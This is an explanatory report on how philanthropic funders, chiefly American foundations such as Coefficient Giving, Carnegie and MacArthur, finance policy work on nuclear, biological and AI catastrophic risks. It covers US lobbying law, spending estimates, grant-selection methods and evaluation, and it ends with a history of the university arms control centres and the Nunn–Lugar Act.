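# How philanthropic funders shape policy on catastrophic risks and international security

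## The funders, their money and the legal limits on it

A global catastrophic risk is a possible event that could kill many millions of people across the world. The usual examples are nuclear war and an engineered pandemic, and over the past decade a growing number of donors have added disasters from advanced AI. Governments hold most of the means of preventing such events because they command the arsenals, license the laboratories and write the laws. Private donors pay for much of the research, unofficial diplomacy, training and advocacy surrounding government decisions on these risks.

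Philanthropic funders put their money into a policy ecosystem, meaning the think tanks, university centres, advocacy groups, journalists, officials and funders who work on one area of policy. An ecosystem can be very small. The managers of Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, which pools money from several donors, describe nuclear policy as the work of "a small circle of decision-makers and the people who advise them". If they are right, a few million dollars can reach most of the people who shape it. Most of the funders are American, so US tax law sets most of the limits on what they can do. Most of the evidence about them is also American.

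### What the money buys

Research is the most straightforward thing these funders pay for. Longview's fund supports analysis of how missile defence or AI-enabled targeting might upset nuclear deterrence, and its managers want proposals finished before officials need them. Grants for AI research are larger. In a September 2026 post, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving described a three-year, $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress.

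Funders also pay to train people. In 2019 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some students around Stanford were running on the side to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The first cohort had five fellows. The programme, now called MATS, takes about 100 fellows at a time, several times a year, according to the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) by Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger.

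Meetings cost much less. Track II dialogues bring together non-officials from rival countries to talk about security, and Track 1.5 dialogues also include serving officials. In *Global Catastrophic Risks Program*, Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, estimates that all philanthropic spending on such talks involving the United States is $1 million to $4 million a year.

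Advocacy means trying to influence a decision by persuading officials or the public. Ploughshares' *Our Grantees* lists a grant to J Street, a pro-Israel lobby group that favours diplomacy, for mobilising its national network in support of a peaceful settlement with Iran. Donors also occasionally pay for direct operations, which themselves remove some of the danger. In 2002 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, helped pay to move highly enriched uranium out of a research institute near Belgrade.

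Only advocacy runs into the lobbying rules. How hard it runs into them depends on who is giving.

### Kinds of giver

A private foundation is a charity that gets its money mainly from one donor, family or company. The long-standing example in this field is Carnegie Corporation of New York, endowed by the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie. Over four decades it has made more than 600 nuclear security grants worth over $160 million in total, not adjusted for inflation. US law requires a private foundation to pay out roughly 5 per cent of its assets each year. The foundation can freely fund research, training, meetings and operations, but it may not earmark a grant for lobbying and owes an excise tax if it does.

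A public charity gets its money from many sources and may do limited lobbying. It can either keep lobbying to an "insubstantial" part of its activities or choose a spending formula with a ceiling of $1 million a year. It can also pay others to lobby. In a letter to a charity, the US tax authority (IRS, 2004) confirmed that community foundations with public charity status may earmark grants for lobbying if they count the money towards their own lobbying limits. The Ploughshares Fund is a public charity, so it can do more political work than Carnegie can.

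Two other vehicles, pooled funds and donor-advised funds, are usually run by public charities. In a pooled fund, several donors combine their money and one team chooses the grants, as at Longview. In a donor-advised fund, each donor has a separate account, takes the tax deduction when paying in, and recommends grants later, with no legal deadline. Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026), in *Gilded Giving 2026*, a report highly critical of large donors, calculated that four of the biggest sponsors of these accounts held an average of $6.84 in assets for every dollar they granted.

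A 501(c)(4) advocacy group, named after a section of the tax code, may lobby without limit as long as it serves its stated social purpose, but its donors get no charitable deduction. A private foundation can give to one, but under stricter conditions than when it gives to a public charity. The grant agreement must forbid the group from lobbying with the money, and the foundation must make "all reasonable efforts" to see that the group complies.

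Some donors avoid the legal limits on charities by giving through a company they own, as Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan did in 2015 when they set up the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. Such a company can lobby, back candidates and invest for profit. It has no minimum payout and does not have to publish its grants. The owners get no tax deduction until the money reaches a charity.

Coefficient Giving is harder to classify. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna have a private foundation, Good Ventures. Tuna said in a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a university centre on philanthropy, that instead of hiring staff at the foundation, they worked with the charity evaluator GiveWell to build a separate organisation whose research and recommendations any donor could use. That organisation became Coefficient, which directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes,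 from global health to farm animals, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures.

### How a private foundation can support a group that lobbies

The legal definition of lobbying is narrower than the everyday one. It covers attempts to influence a legislative body. Communicating with legislators or their staff counts as lobbying only if the communication reflects a view on specific legislation. Communication with the general public must normally include a call to action as well. Nonpartisan analysis and technical advice to a legislature don't count as lobbying. According to the IRS letter, pressing executive officials about regulations and other decisions that need no legislation doesn't count either.

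That last exclusion matters a great deal for security policy because presidents and ministries decide so much of it alone. A foundation could openly pay for a campaign to persuade the Pentagon to take missiles off high alert. But Treasury regulations count a treaty that needs the Senate's consent as legislation from the time American negotiators begin to discuss its terms with the other parties, so a campaign urging senators to approve an arms control treaty is lobbying.

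The simplest lawful way to fund a group that lobbies is core support, a grant the group may spend as it sees fit. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* gives the example of a charity that tells a foundation it spends a small part of its effort on changing state mental health law. The foundation makes the grant anyway, without earmarking it, and owes no tax even if the charity later spends the money on that legislative work.

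The IRS's *Specific project grants* describes a second test for grants tied to one project. The foundation must not earmark the money for lobbying, and its grants to the project for the year must not exceed the charity's budget for the project's non-lobbying activities. The foundation must also have a budget signed by an officer of the charity and no reason to doubt it.

Alliance for Justice's *How Can Foundations Support Policy Change* (2021), a guide for charities and their funders, gives the example of a charity planning a $100,000 project on access to health care. The charity will spend $80,000 on education and $20,000 on lobbying the Texas legislature to expand Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. A private foundation may give up to $80,000, and the charity has to find the other $20,000 elsewhere.

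But the remaining money can come from another private foundation. If two foundations each give $50,000 without earmarking any of it, each gift is below $80,000, yet together they cover the whole project, including the lobbying. The IRS letter allows this because a foundation need not consider the project's other sources of funds, even if the charity mentions only other private foundations. A single foundation could not fund the whole project, so the checklist in Alliance for Justice's *The Project Grant Rule* (2023) rules out a sole funder.

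If the charity spends $30,000 on lobbying instead of the $20,000 it budgeted, foundations that met the conditions when they gave owe no tax for that year. But they now have reason to distrust its next budget, and a foundation that pays a second instalment anyway may owe tax if the charity overspends again.

In practice, some foundations set themselves stricter rules than the law does. The IRS considers a grant earmarked for lobbying only if there is an oral or written agreement that it will be used for that purpose. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Project Grant Rule Guidance* (2024) defines earmarking more broadly, as an agreement to use the money for any specific purpose, and warns staff that a conversation about how the grantee will spend it can count. Alliance for Justice attributes such differences to sparse regulations, which foundations have had to interpret for themselves. When foundations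 refuse to fund a group's work involving a legislature, the reason may therefore be their own rules rather than the law.

### How much they spend

No official statistics cover this spending. The best recent figures come from Founders Pledge and Coefficient, Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy*, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from the grantmaking platform Manifund. All four organisations raise or direct money for the causes whose funding they count, so they have some reason to present those causes as underfunded.

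| Risk | Period | Philanthropic spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yearly rate, as of 2026 | About $45 million worldwide | Longview Philanthropy |
| Biological, catastrophic risks only | Yearly rate, as of 2026 | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Founders Pledge |
| Biological, one funder | 2026, to September | Over $150 million | Coefficient Giving |
| AI | 2025 | About $566 million | Sum of funders listed by Manifund |
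| AI | 2026, expected | About $1.85 billion | Sum of funders listed by Manifund |

Philanthropic funding for nuclear issues has hardly changed in cash terms, so it has shrunk after inflation. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) put it at about $47 million a year, using a database of grants from 2014 to 2020. Roughly $15 million of that came from a single donor, the MacArthur Foundation, which has since left the field. Single years are a poor guide to the total, as the Peace and Security Funding Map's figures fall from $83.7 million in 2018 to $27.2 million in 2021, according to a forecasting page, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*. Longview says that less than half of today's money goes to the work it considers most relevant to catastrophe.

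The funding estimate for biology depends on what one counts. Philanthropists give far more for vaccines against familiar diseases and routine surveillance than for defences against an engineered pandemic, though some of that spending would also help against one. Even if only those defences count, the lower end of the Founders Pledge range looks out of date. Coefficient alone gave $30 million in 2024 and $65 million in 2025, and had passed $150 million by September 2026.

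The AI figures need the most care. Manifund warns that some money appears twice, for instance when Coefficient gives to an organisation that makes its own grants. The 2026 column also mixes committed money with targets and guesses. It includes $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, an AI company's charitable arm that had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by November. Older estimates also fit poorly with these figures. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about twenty times what AI safety received in 2024. That implies at least $450 million for AI safety in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with $566 million for 2025, when the largest donor doubled its giving, unless Manifund's list omits many funders.

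Coefficient committed $168 million to AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Field-building means paying for people and institutions so that a community of experts exists before it is needed. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million. If the 2026 forecasts are roughly right, donors are now spending about forty times as much on AI risk as on nuclear risk, and more than half of the AI money passes through Coefficient.

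### Tax changes and political pressure since 2025

These sums are small compared with the wealth that American foundations hold. Private foundations had nearly $2 trillion in assets by mid-2026, according to *Foundation assets keep growing amid tax threats* (Cohn, 2026). A 5 per cent payout would be about $100 billion a year, and all nuclear risk philanthropy worldwide amounts to less than 0.05 per cent of that. The largest foundations pay out little more than the 5 per cent minimum. Collins and colleagues found a median payout of 5.1 per cent in 2024 among the 144 with endowments above $1 billion.

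The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, passed in July 2025, changed the tax treatment of charitable gifts. From 2026, donors who itemise their deductions can deduct only the part of their giving that exceeds 0.5 per cent of their income, and those in the top tax bracket save at most 35 cents in income tax per dollar deducted, down from 37. Many rich donors gave early to avoid these limits, and Collins and colleagues report record payments into donor-advised funds before the provisions took effect. Donors cannot take that money back, but it may not reach working charities for years. The House of Representatives had also voted to raise the tax on the largest foundations' investment income from 1.39 per cent to 10 per cent. The Senate dropped the increase, but Cohn reported that by June 2026 the administration was considering new taxes on foundations.

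Foundations can now rely less on the government to apply tax law without regard to politics, although the lobbying rules have not changed. In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026) on September 2, two Democratic senators asked the Treasury about a *New York Post* report on plans to revoke the tax exemptions of left-leaning organisations, including George Soros's Open Society Foundations. According to the report, officials were drawing up the plans and hoped to finish much of the work before the midterm elections. The senators linked the report to a September 2025 presidential memorandum on domestic terrorism and to a Justice Department order that December to trace the financial sponsors of "Antifa-aligned extremists". Both oppose the administration, and they were responding to a press report of plans, not to completed revocations.

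None of the organisations they name is mainly a funder of work on catastrophic risk. Still, if a charity lost its exemption, its donors would also lose their tax deductions, and private foundations could keep funding it only under the stricter conditions that now apply to 501(c)(4) groups. Collins and colleagues argue that many large funders have responded to the pressure by staying quiet or adjusting their missions in advance.

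## How funders choose grants and judge their effect

Funders of work on catastrophic risk choose their grants in two main ways. Some fix a goal and work backwards to the grants. Others compare causes, then look for a few grants that might achieve an enormous amount. Both groups find it harder to judge their effect than a funder of malaria nets does, because in most years no catastrophe happens, whether or not the grants did any good.

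### Starting from a goal

A foundation that starts from a goal, such as fewer nuclear weapons, writes a theory of change, which lists the steps by which its grants should lead to that goal. It then funds those steps and checks whether each has happened. The MacArthur Foundation worked this way on nuclear security, and asked whether it had a "line of sight" to its goal.

The Walton Family Foundation, which funds American school reform, has described the method in more detail. In *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, Holley, Carr and King explain on the foundation's behalf how it planned a 2011 grant to the New Teacher Project, a charity. The foundation expected the charity to publish a report on teacher quality that would attract press coverage, then downloads, and eventually have some influence on policymakers. Walton's grantees have to state who will do what, by when, how much will change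 and how the change will be measured. They can formally amend these measures if circumstances shift. The New Teacher Project briefed senior officials and the US education secretary cited its report, which Walton took as evidence of success.

A plan like this helps a foundation find out which step failed, but the easiest steps to measure come early. Downloads show that people noticed a report, but they don't show whether any school changed how it treats its teachers. In nuclear policy, the later steps are even further from a grantee's control because they may depend on an election in Washington or a decision in Moscow.

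### Comparing causes

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, built its approach around choosing which problems to work on before choosing grants. It compares problems by their importance (how many individuals they affect, and how badly), neglectedness (how little money and attention others give them) and tractability (how much progress extra money could bring). Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) illustrates neglectedness with tuberculosis: cancer kills roughly eight times as many people but attracts about 100 times as much research money.

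Some people who use the criteria multiply them together:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1 per cent of the problem solved) × (per cent solved per 1 per cent more resources) × (per cent more resources per extra dollar)

The three terms are importance, tractability and neglectedness. An extra $1 million increases funding by 10 per cent in a field that has $10 million, but by only 0.1 per cent in a field that has $1 billion.

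*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, a post on an effective altruism forum, objects that other donors may have stayed away because they know something about a cause's importance or tractability that the newcomer doesn't.

Open Philanthropy first applied this approach to catastrophic risks in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), a short investigation based mainly on conversations with two specialists. The paper argued that governments and companies may have too little incentive to prevent unlikely disasters when the whole world would share the benefit. Open Philanthropy's staff found no reliable estimate of the overall risk, and they admitted that they didn't really understand how more money would reduce it.

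A few months later Berger, in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, compared the individual risks. He thought they did well on importance and neglectedness but badly on tractability, partly because a donor would struggle to know whether a grant had made any difference. He gave natural disasters a low priority. If humanity had faced a 10 per cent chance of extinction every 10,000 years, it would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of lasting 300,000 years, so the natural risk is probably much lower than that. He added that this reasoning is somewhat suspect, since only a species that had survived could use it. Nor is a long record of survival evidence that technologies only a few decades old are safe.

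Berger put biosecurity first, then research on deliberately cooling the climate, then, tentatively, AI. He thought nuclear war could do as much harm as any of these, but philanthropists already gave tens of millions of dollars a year to work on it. Apart from climate change, he knew of no other risk that received more than single-digit millions. On AI, he was inclined to defer to the majority of researchers, who weren't worried. His colleague Holden Karnofsky disagreed in a note added to the post, arguing that the stakes justified work on AI even if it was unlikely to have any effect.

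By early 2015 Open Philanthropy had come to see AI as highly important. A conference had led to an open letter in which a wide range of experts acknowledged real risks, and Elon Musk had then committed $10 million to research. His gift also made it harder to tell how neglected the field still was.

Donors now spend far more on AI risk than on nuclear risk, so neglectedness, which counted against nuclear security in 2014, would now count in its favour. Coefficient Giving also now gives more weight to importance and less to tractability, and will enter a crowded field if the problem is big enough. Its choices therefore depend more on estimates of how likely and how deadly each catastrophe is, which its staff couldn't find in 2014.

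### Hits-based giving

Once a funder has chosen a cause, it must decide how much failure to accept. In a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky argued for hits-based giving, which means accepting that most grants will achieve little because a few may achieve a great deal. He compared a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths with another of the same size that has a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, and Karnofsky would value them equally.

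Karnofsky concluded that a funder looking for hits shouldn't insist on strong evidence, defer to expert opinion or put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest. He shared a house with friends who had similar interests, and he didn't want to exclude the people whose advice he valued most. He proposed safeguards such as disclosing relationships to decision-makers and seeking out opposing views.

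His evidence was historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, and the heiress Katharine McCormick paid for early work on the contraceptive pill. His third case, the rise of the conservative legal movement in the United States, came from a book by the political scientist Steven Teles. Karnofsky conceded in a footnote that these cases might suffer from survivorship bias, since nobody had counted the failures. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, another forum post, proposed a study to find out and offered $1,500 to whoever did it. The answer matters because if the chance of success in Karnofsky's example is 1 per cent rather than 10, the risky grant prevents 50 deaths on average and the safe one is ten times better.

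Coefficient Giving's more recent statement, *Hits-Based Giving*, is more cautious. It says that the organisation's models and intuitions are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, which is a practical reason to prefer safer grants. It also rules out funding a project if staff aren't sure what success would look like, which is close to asking for a theory of change. Its three examples of hits are a protein design laboratory, the campaign to allow more housing in American cities, and corporate pledges on caged hens. Its only example of policy work to prevent a catastrophe, advocacy for pandemic preparedness after Covid-19, is listed among the disappointments. Most of the funding proposed for preparedness was never authorised.

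The comparison with venture capital, which Karnofsky also used, is flawed because a grant can leave the world worse off, whereas shareholders in a failed start-up lose only what they put in. A forum discussion, *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, gives dangerous virology experiments and fiercer competition between AI laboratories as examples. Coefficient tries to deal with this risk by considering the worst plausible outcome of each grant as well as the best.

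### Other choices a funder faces

Funders can give core support or project grants. Core support lets a group change its plans when the political situation changes, while a project grant makes it easier for the funder to see what its money paid for. Karnofsky preferred to back strong leaders with few or no conditions rather than pay unremarkable organisations to carry out a funder's plan.

**Open calls or active grantmaking.** In an open call, a funder invites applications and picks the best. In active grantmaking, it designs a project and finds people to run it. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* suggests writing a plan for a new organisation and pitching it to possible founders. Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* gives an example of each approach. The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, which Founders Pledge set up with three other funders, received nearly 500 applications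 in its first open call and chose 12, for grants totalling $5.44 million. Founders Pledge also worked with the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis to develop a $400,000 project on how to end a nuclear war, based on an idea from Founders Pledge's own research.

An open call can bring in ideas the funder would never have had, though about 97 per cent of applicants to this one received no funding. Active grantmaking can fill a gap that no applicant has noticed, but the funder then has to judge a proposal it helped to write.

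**One large grant or many small ones** In 2015 Open Philanthropy aimed for at least one "big bet" (a full-time hire or a grant of $5 million or more) while still making smaller grants after a lighter investigation. Small grants spread the risk of error but take more staff time per dollar, and staff time can be a serious constraint. Favaloro, who made grants for technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its spending in the field, though he had also found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund.

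**Spending now or later.** A funder that holds money back can earn a return on it and have it available in a crisis. In 2025 the Founders Pledge fund for catastrophic risks took in $8.25 million and granted $1.68 million, and in early December it still held $7.46 million. Its managers planned to spend most of that in the following quarters, and said they needed to balance quick responses to crises against slower work. One reason to spend early is that a funder learns from making grants. Open Philanthropy found that its willingness to fund a cause largely determined which opportunities it heard about, and called this "giving to learn". Experts also take years to train, so a funder that waits for a policy window (a short period when officials are ready to act) may find that nobody has an idea ready.

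### The break-even calculation

Some donors compare grants on catastrophic risk with a charity whose results are easier to measure. GiveWell estimates in *Our Top Charities* that its four recommended programmes, which include malaria nets and vitamin A supplements, saved a life for every $3,500 to $5,500 granted between 2022 and 2024. If the benchmark is $5,000 per life, a $200,000 grant for talks between nuclear powers has to save 40 lives on average to do as well.

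The average number of lives saved is the death toll of the catastrophe multiplied by the reduction in its probability. For a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people:

required reduction = 40 ÷ 100,000,000 = 1 in 2.5 million

The choice of benchmark matters less than the death toll. The required reduction in probability is about 1 in 1.75 million at $3,500 a life and about 1 in 2.75 million at $5,500. If the catastrophe would kill 1 million people, the required reduction is 1 in 25,000.

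This makes small grants look very attractive. Most people would readily believe that regular meetings between well-connected Americans and Chinese make war less likely by one part in 2.5 million. Founders Pledge's *Introducing the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* even says that a simple cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify some work on these risks.

But nobody can observe a change this small. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* combines several forecasts into a yearly probability of nuclear war of about 1 per cent, and cites another estimate of 0.1 to 10 per cent. A reduction of 1 in 2.5 million would take a 1 per cent risk down to 0.99996 per cent. A researcher would need hundreds of billions of years of records to tell those two figures apart by counting wars. The gap between the ends of the 0.1 to 10 per cent range is about 250,000 times as large as the grant's effect.

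An increase in the risk would be just as undetectable. Founders Pledge points out that states that gave up nuclear weapons might turn to biological ones, so even disarmament could conceivably make the world more dangerous. If a grant is as likely to raise the risk by 1 in 2.5 million as to lower it by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero.

The calculation also makes small grants look easier to justify, because the required effect shrinks with the size of the grant. A budget of $1 billion, roughly what Coefficient expected to spend on AI risk in 2026, would have to reduce the probability of a catastrophe on this scale by 1 in 500, which many people would dispute. If the money were split into 5,000 grants of $200,000, each would have to reduce the probability by only 1 in 2.5 million, so someone who doubted the programme as a whole could easily approve every grant in it.

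So a funder learns little when a grant passes the test, and can't use it to choose between a dialogue, a training course and a research project, since all three pass. A failure can be informative if the risk is well understood. Berger put the remaining chance of a globally catastrophic asteroid impact at about 1 in 100,000 over the next century. If such an impact would kill 100 million people, removing the risk entirely would save 1,000 lives on average. At GiveWell's estimated cost per life saved, that is worth about $5 million, so a $50 million programme would fail. Even the benchmark is uncertain, since GiveWell describes its cost-effectiveness figures as "extremely rough" despite having high-quality field studies to work from.

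### Judging influence on policy

Since funders can't observe changes in risk, they usually ask whether a grant changed policy. They then have to rely on argument to show that the policy lowered the risk.

Even a grant's effect on policy is hard to judge. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, Teles and Schmitt (2011) compared two American campaigns that used similar strategies, one for health care reform and one for a cap on carbon emissions. Both spent years preparing and building coalitions. Congress passed the health care law in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might have been mainly luck, so a funder that judged the campaigns by their results could easily learn the wrong lesson. Tactics that worked once may also stop working when opponents adapt.

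"The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy", by Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, recommends that funders support a wide range of organisations and strategies, and judge the whole set of grants over as long a period as possible, because a law may be undone after it passes, as the US tax reform of 1986 was. Its most radical suggestion is to evaluate advocates rather than particular acts of advocacy. A good evaluator would work like an intelligence analyst, piecing together unreliable accounts from people with their own interests, and would ask whom policymakers listen to and how well an organisation adapts.

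Professional evaluators accepted part of this. Devlin-Foltz, replying in *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, agreed that evaluation can rarely establish exactly who caused a change, but said it can help advocates find out which of their assumptions were wrong. Teles and Schmitt answered that many of the new tools make judgement look like rigour. One planning guide, for example, offered 43 components for building a "logic model", and evaluators had to use their own judgement to choose among them.

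Two methods are meant to make that judgement more rigorous. In process tracing, an evaluator works out what evidence the claimed influence would have left, then looks for it. Suppose a think tank says that its report persuaded a defence ministry to give notice of missile tests. If the ministry had drafted the rule before the report came out, the claim fails. If an internal memo copies an unusual passage from the report, the claim is much stronger. By this standard, the education secretary's citation shows that the New Teacher Project's work reached him, but not that he would have acted differently without it. The method is harder to use in security policy because the most useful documents are often secret.

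Contribution analysis starts from the theory of change. The evaluator gathers evidence for each step, considers what else could explain the result, and asks whether the grant was plausibly one of the causes. It doesn't quantify counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened with the grant and what would have happened without it.

Some funders still want a number for a campaign's effect. The Hewlett Foundation, which had supported the publication of Teles and Schmitt's paper, worked with the consultancy Redstone on a scoring system. As *Assessing Advocacy* in the Stanford Social Innovation Review explains, evaluators score nine conditions for success, such as an open policy window and powerful supporters inside government. They use the scores to estimate the chances that a proposal will get onto the agenda, be adopted and be carried out, and multiply the three. They do this once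 with the campaign and once without, and the difference is the campaign's estimated contribution.

Suppose the three chances with the campaign are 80, 50 and 90 per cent, which multiply to 36 per cent overall. If the chance of adoption would be 20 per cent without the campaign, instead of 50, the overall chance falls to about 14 per cent, so the campaign contributes about 22 percentage points. The expected return is that contribution multiplied by the value of the policy and divided by the cost of the campaign. Hewlett used this method to compare clean electricity campaigns. In its top state, it estimated the chance of a stronger renewable energy requirement at about 90 per cent with its grants and its own contribution at 50 percentage points, which implies a chance of about 40 per cent without them.

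Redstone argues against relying on intuition by citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who found that experts develop reliable intuition only where events are fairly regular and they get long practice at learning the patterns. Advocacy meets neither condition. This is a good objection to Teles and Schmitt, but it also applies to the scoring system, since experts supply the scores. The value of a policy is also harder to measure for catastrophic risks, because a funder trying to prevent nuclear war has no unit comparable to the gigawatts of renewable power that Hewlett could use.

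An estimate of a grant's leverage, the amount of other money that each dollar sets in motion, can depend heavily on one judgement. Founders Pledge estimated the leverage of grants that preceded the Nunn–Lugar Act of 1991, under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. It assumed that $10 million of philanthropy was 10 per cent responsible for $5 billion of government spending, a return of 50 to 1. Founders Pledge says the 10 per cent is subjective, and at 1 per cent the return would be 5 to 1.

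A grantee's record over many years should depend less on luck than any single result, and Coefficient says that past performance is one of the better predictors it has found. But wins are rare in politics, so even a long record can mislead. If a strong group wins one campaign in ten and a weak group one in twenty, then after ten campaigns each, there is a 35 per cent chance that the strong group has won nothing and a 40 per cent chance that the weak group has won at least once. In Firetail's interview *A shield not a sword*, Teles compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, meaning that a group has to be ready but the timing of its success is mostly luck.

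Teles and Schmitt suggest that evaluators also ask a group's peers about its work, but warn that rivals for the same money may be too harsh and friends too generous. Both problems are likely to be worse in a field as small as nuclear policy, where many experts know each other and apply to the same few funders.

Coefficient also tests its staff's judgement by having them forecast the odds that a grant will succeed and track the results. If an officer gives many bills a 30 per cent chance of passing, the organisation can eventually see whether about 30 per cent of them pass. It has no comparable way to check the officer's belief that those bills would make a catastrophe less likely.

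## University arms control centres and the Nunn–Lugar Act, 1973–1991

In March 1973 the board of the Ford Foundation set aside $4.5 million for research and teaching on arms control and international security. In 1991 the director of a Harvard centre set up with that money helped to draft the Nunn–Lugar Act, and the United States then spent more than $15 billion dismantling and securing Soviet weapons. Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation paid for much of the work in between. Carnegie says that a study it funded led to the law, a claim that can be tested against several participants' written accounts and the public Senate debate.

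### A second generation of experts

In *University-Government-Foundation Collaboration on Arms Control and Security Policy in the United States*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista (2025) traces the funding of such research, drawing partly on his own experience at Cornell. From the Second World War into the 1960s, the government secretly funded some of it through its wartime intelligence service and then the CIA. Most of that money went to Princeton and Yale. Private foundations took over as the main funders in the 1970s.

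McGeorge Bundy, president of the Ford Foundation, had been a dean at Harvard and then national security adviser to President Kennedy. Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist, had advised President Eisenhower on disarmament. Both worried that the arms control experts of the wartime generation would retire without successors. Steven Miller, a longtime member of the Harvard centre, tells a story that he says might be true, in which the two came up with the idea of university centres over a pitcher of martinis in Aspen, Colorado.

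Bundy made the centres a personal priority and bypassed Ford's usual procedures. Ford chose the universities and offered them the money, so this was active grantmaking as well as field-building. Harvard received $3 million, two-thirds of the total, and used it to open its Center for Science and International Affairs. Cornell received $400,000 over five years. MIT and a graduate institute in Geneva were also among the first recipients, and Stanford received a similar grant at about the same time.

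Harvard's centre funded 11 fellows in its first year and 21 in its second. More than 400 people held fellowships there over the next quarter-century, though other donors helped pay for them.

Ford's money expanded Cornell's existing Peace Studies Program, founded in 1970. Researchers there had studied civilian casualties of the American air war in Indochina, and Cornell became better known for critics of the arms race than for future officials. By contrast, Ashton Carter and William Perry, who both became secretary of defense, came from the centres at Harvard and Stanford respectively. Evangelista suggests that geography partly explains the difference, since Cornell is remote and its faculty travel to Washington less. Ford's stated aim was to train people who could give expert guidance on arms control, but it couldn't determine whether they would do so from inside or outside the government.

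### Carnegie and MacArthur in the 1980s

Carnegie Corporation of New York started its Avoiding Nuclear War programme in 1983, a year after the psychiatrist David Hamburg became its president. The programme had spent $50 million by 1990, according to *Carnegie Corporation and Russia* (2005), the foundation's review of its own grants. About half went to work on the Soviet Union. Carnegie paid for graduate training at universities such as Columbia and Stanford, joint study groups of Soviet and American scientists, and policy research at Harvard and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

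Carnegie grants also paid for Aspen Institute retreats and breakfasts where members of Congress could question Soviet specialists and occasionally Soviet officials. Senator Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat who once sat on Carnegie's board, credits the foundation with paying for trips to Moscow on which he could talk frankly with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

MacArthur entered the field in 1984 and spent more. Ruth Adams, a former editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, ran its programme for seven years and gave $133 million to 655 recipients, an average of about $200,000 each. Evangelista recounts that Adams supported anthropologists and sociologists as well as the usual security specialists, and that some of the physicists MacArthur funded campaigned against President Reagan's plan for a missile shield.

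MacArthur also made seven grants to Brookings between December 1984 and December 1989, the last worth $5 million over five years. With that money and Carnegie's, John Steinbruner of Brookings worked with Carter at Harvard and Perry at Stanford on an idea they called cooperative security. They proposed that the two superpowers reduce the danger by agreeing to cut their arsenals and to be open about how they secured their nuclear technology. The W. Alton Jones Foundation, a smaller funder, supported Steinbruner's early work.

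Carnegie's review acknowledges a common criticism that its grants were "top-heavy" and concentrated on elites and leading universities. The criticism was probably fair, but by 1991 the experts Carnegie supported already knew the senators who would have to act.

### Nuclear weapons in a collapsing state

Senators described the danger in the Congressional Record's *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act* (1991). The Soviet Union had about 27,000 nuclear weapons, or 30,000 by some senators' figures. Most were in Russia, but Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus would have the third, fourth and eighth largest arsenals in the world if they became separate countries. Ukrainians were due to vote on independence on 1 December.

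Senator Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, worried most about the smaller, short-range weapons, which the Soviet army had spread more widely among the republics than its long-range missiles. Soviet safeguards had prevented anyone from seizing or using a weapon without permission for over 40 years, but they might not hold if social order broke down. Around 20 November the Soviet defence ministry warned that people had stolen military equipment from army units in some areas. Thousands of weapons scientists might also lose their jobs and sell their skills abroad.

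Gorbachev had promised to eliminate whole categories of these weapons, including nuclear artillery shells and mines, and Soviet officials said they would like American help to destroy almost 15,000 weapons. They were short of storage sites, transport and dismantling plants. One of Gorbachev's aides told American officials that the Soviet military would need 40 years to dismantle its arsenal with the facilities it had.

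At Harvard, Carter and his colleagues had been studying the same problem. Their report, *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, explained how Soviet control over nuclear weapons could fail and recommended that the United States pay to help prevent it. They belonged to a task force that Carnegie had funded through Brookings, with some support from MacArthur. Carter later recalled that the study did not yet have an audience among people in power.

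### November 1991

Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, was working on the problem before Carter briefed him. *Nunn-Lugar Report*, by the historian Benjamin Soskis (2013), collects the participants' accounts. In August, just after hardliners had failed to overthrow Gorbachev, Nunn was at an Aspen Institute conference in Budapest when another attendee invited him to Moscow. There he met Gorbachev and became convinced that the United States had to help keep the weapons under central control.

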